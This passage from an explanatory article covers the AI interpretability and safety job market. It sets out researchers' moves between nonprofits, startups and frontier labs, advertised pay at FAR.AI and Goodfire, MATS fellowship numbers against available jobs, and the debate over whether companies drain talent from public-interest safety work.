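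All eight worked for nonprofits in January 2025, but none of the seven whose current position is known still does. Ortega stayed at Apollo, which became a company. These eight aren't typical of the field, since co-authors of a prominent paper are more likely than most researchers to receive good job offers. However, their careers show how easily experienced people can move between nonprofits, startups, government and frontier labs.

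### Pay and promotion

In 2022, people who wanted to do interpretability research usually had to join a frontier lab or a doctoral programme, or live on a grant. The new organizations added salaried jobs, some of them well paid. The table shows annual pay from job advertisements, except for the frontier labs, where the figure is Kidd's estimate.

| Employer | Post | Annual pay |
|---|---|---|
| FAR.AI | Research engineer (early advertisement) | $80,000–175,000 |
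| FAR.AI | Research scientist | $120,000–190,000 |
| FAR.AI | Senior research engineer | $150,000–250,000 |
| Goodfire | Research scientist | $200,000–400,000, plus shares |
| Frontier labs | Junior software engineer | About $350,000 |

FAR.AI's lowest pay range comes from its 2022 advertisement *Research Engineer (Expression of Interest)*, and the other two come from its later advertisements *Research Scientist* and *Senior Research Engineer*. Its pay seems to have risen, although the jobs differ in seniority. The midpoint of the range in Goodfire's *Research Scientist* is $300,000, nearly twice the midpoint of FAR.AI's range for a research scientist. Goodfire also offers shares, which could be worth much more or nothing. In *Head of Engineering (Research)*, FAR.AI advises people who want shares, or who value pay above everything else, to look elsewhere.

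Kidd thinks researchers lose income because they work for a nonprofit rather than because they work on safety. Safety researchers at the frontier labs earn as much as their colleagues. Some nonprofits also try to compete on pay, and Kidd believed the evaluator METR paid more than $300,000 for most positions. The difference in pay between Goodfire and FAR.AI therefore comes partly from their legal form and partly from how much each chooses to spend on staff.

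Promotion can be quick. Bloom went from MATS fellow to head of a government team in about two years, and Hobbhahn went from fellow to chief executive even faster. Kidd says that fast-growing safety teams are short of managers. At some frontier labs, one person may supervise 10 to 20 people, and Kidd had heard of a manager at Anthropic who supervised 18. Employers therefore look for recruits who can soon lead a team.

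MATS interviewed 31 research leaders and hiring managers about the people they needed and sorted the answers into three types. "Iterators" run experiments and develop existing ideas, and they are the type most employers want most. "Amplifiers" manage people and projects, and organizations with about 10 to 30 staff want them most. "Connectors" turn theoretical arguments into new lines of research. Few employers advertise for connectors, who often start organizations instead. Kidd gave Hobbhahn, Jesse Hoogland of Timaeus and Paul Riechers of Simplex as examples.

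A doctorate is still valuable. Bushnaq, Heimersheim and Garriga-Alonso all have one, and FAR.AI asks its research scientists for a doctorate or several years of research experience. Kidd found that fellows with earlier research experience did much better at MATS, and he advises many people to stay at university. But someone without a doctorate can now prove their ability with a published project and a mentor's reference, as Bloom did.

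### How many newcomers could the new organizations hire?

The new organizations gave some newcomers their first jobs, but they were too small to employ most of the people who wanted to enter the field. Apollo's staff list grew from about 22 people in January 2026 to about 37 in July, and few, if any, of the 15 or so added posts were in interpretability. Even if MATS fellows had filled all of them, those fellows would have made up only one eighth of a single cohort of 120.

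FAR.AI had more than 30 staff and planned to double in size within 12 to 18 months. If it succeeded and Apollo kept growing at the same pace, the two would add at most about 60 jobs a year, including managers, administrators and policy staff. In 2026 MATS moved from two programmes a year to three. With 120 fellows in each, it would train 360 people a year, about six times the number of new jobs at the two organizations.

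This comparison is inexact because MATS fellows study many subjects besides interpretability, and some already have jobs or university places to return to. But the available figures for interpretability show a similar pattern. Eric Ho guessed in 2025 that the whole field had fewer than 150 full-time researchers, and a single MATS cohort is now nearly that large.

Larger employers have hired many of the other newcomers. In 2025, MATS said that more than 200 of its alumni worked at organizations including Anthropic, Google DeepMind, OpenAI, the UK AI Security Institute and RAND. MATS's list of examples included only one of the new interpretability organizations, Apollo.

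The shortage of jobs may get worse. Kidd cited an estimate that the number of people working in AI safety grows by about 25% a year, while applications to MATS grow by 40% to 70%. If applications grew by 50% a year for three years, they would more than triple, while the number of people in the field would nearly double.

Managers nevertheless told MATS that they had the money and the work for new hires but that most applicants didn't meet their standard. A small organization has to consider how much of its senior researchers' time a recruit will take up. Ten beginners may be less useful to it than one person who can supervise them, so training more beginners doesn't automatically fill its vacancies. Jobs that need no research skills are also very competitive. Kidd reported in *Ryan Kidd*, on the Effective Altruism Forum, that MATS hires only about 2% of applicants for its own operations jobs.

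New organizations can create jobs, which is one reason MATS wants more founders. In autumn 2026 MATS introduced a track for people who plan to start AI safety organizations. If one fellow in ten becomes a founder, each founder would have to create nine jobs to employ the rest. Apollo has exceeded that ratio, but startups often have two or three founders and many stay small.

### Talent drain or a larger field?

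Some people in AI safety worry that companies are taking researchers away from work in the public interest. Charitable money often pays for these researchers' training. A place at MATS in summer 2026 cost up to $27,000 in stipend and computing alone, and a fellow could then join a company that keeps its best results secret. Some critics think many MATS fellows could do more good at a government institute, an independent evaluator or a new organization than at a frontier lab.

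The eight careers give this worry some support. Apollo, which had hoped to become a centre for interpretability, lost Sharkey and Bushnaq to Goodfire. FAR.AI lost Garriga-Alonso and Heimersheim. Pay may not have been the main reason for any of these moves, but a nonprofit that offers half the pay and no shares will find it harder to keep people.

People who defend moves to frontier labs reply that whoever builds the most capable AI needs a good safety team. Some research also requires access to models that outsiders can't study. Researchers who leave a nonprofit can also stay active in the wider field. Sharkey and Bushnaq still publish their methods and train newcomers through MATS, and Heimersheim helped organize a major workshop on mechanistic interpretability in 2025.

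Another reply is that training programmes add far more people to safety than to capabilities research, which aims to make AI more powerful. In the 2024 survey, only one of the 72 respondents worked on capabilities, and two others who did so answered too late to be counted. If 1,000 people work on safety and 10,000 on capabilities, a programme that adds 80 people to safety and 10 to capabilities lowers the ratio of capabilities to safety researchers from 10 to 1 to about 9.3 to 1. This argument assumes that everyone's work is equally important and that safety research doesn't also make models more capable. The two kinds of research can be hard to separate, as Goodfire's work on training shows.

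Both sides could be right, because they are counting different people. MATS and the new fellowships have increased the number of beginners, but employers have the most trouble finding experienced researchers who can choose a good problem and lead a team. A nonprofit that loses one can't simply replace them with a recent fellow. A larger field will make up for such losses only if enough newcomers become leaders and some of those leaders choose to work for nonprofits.
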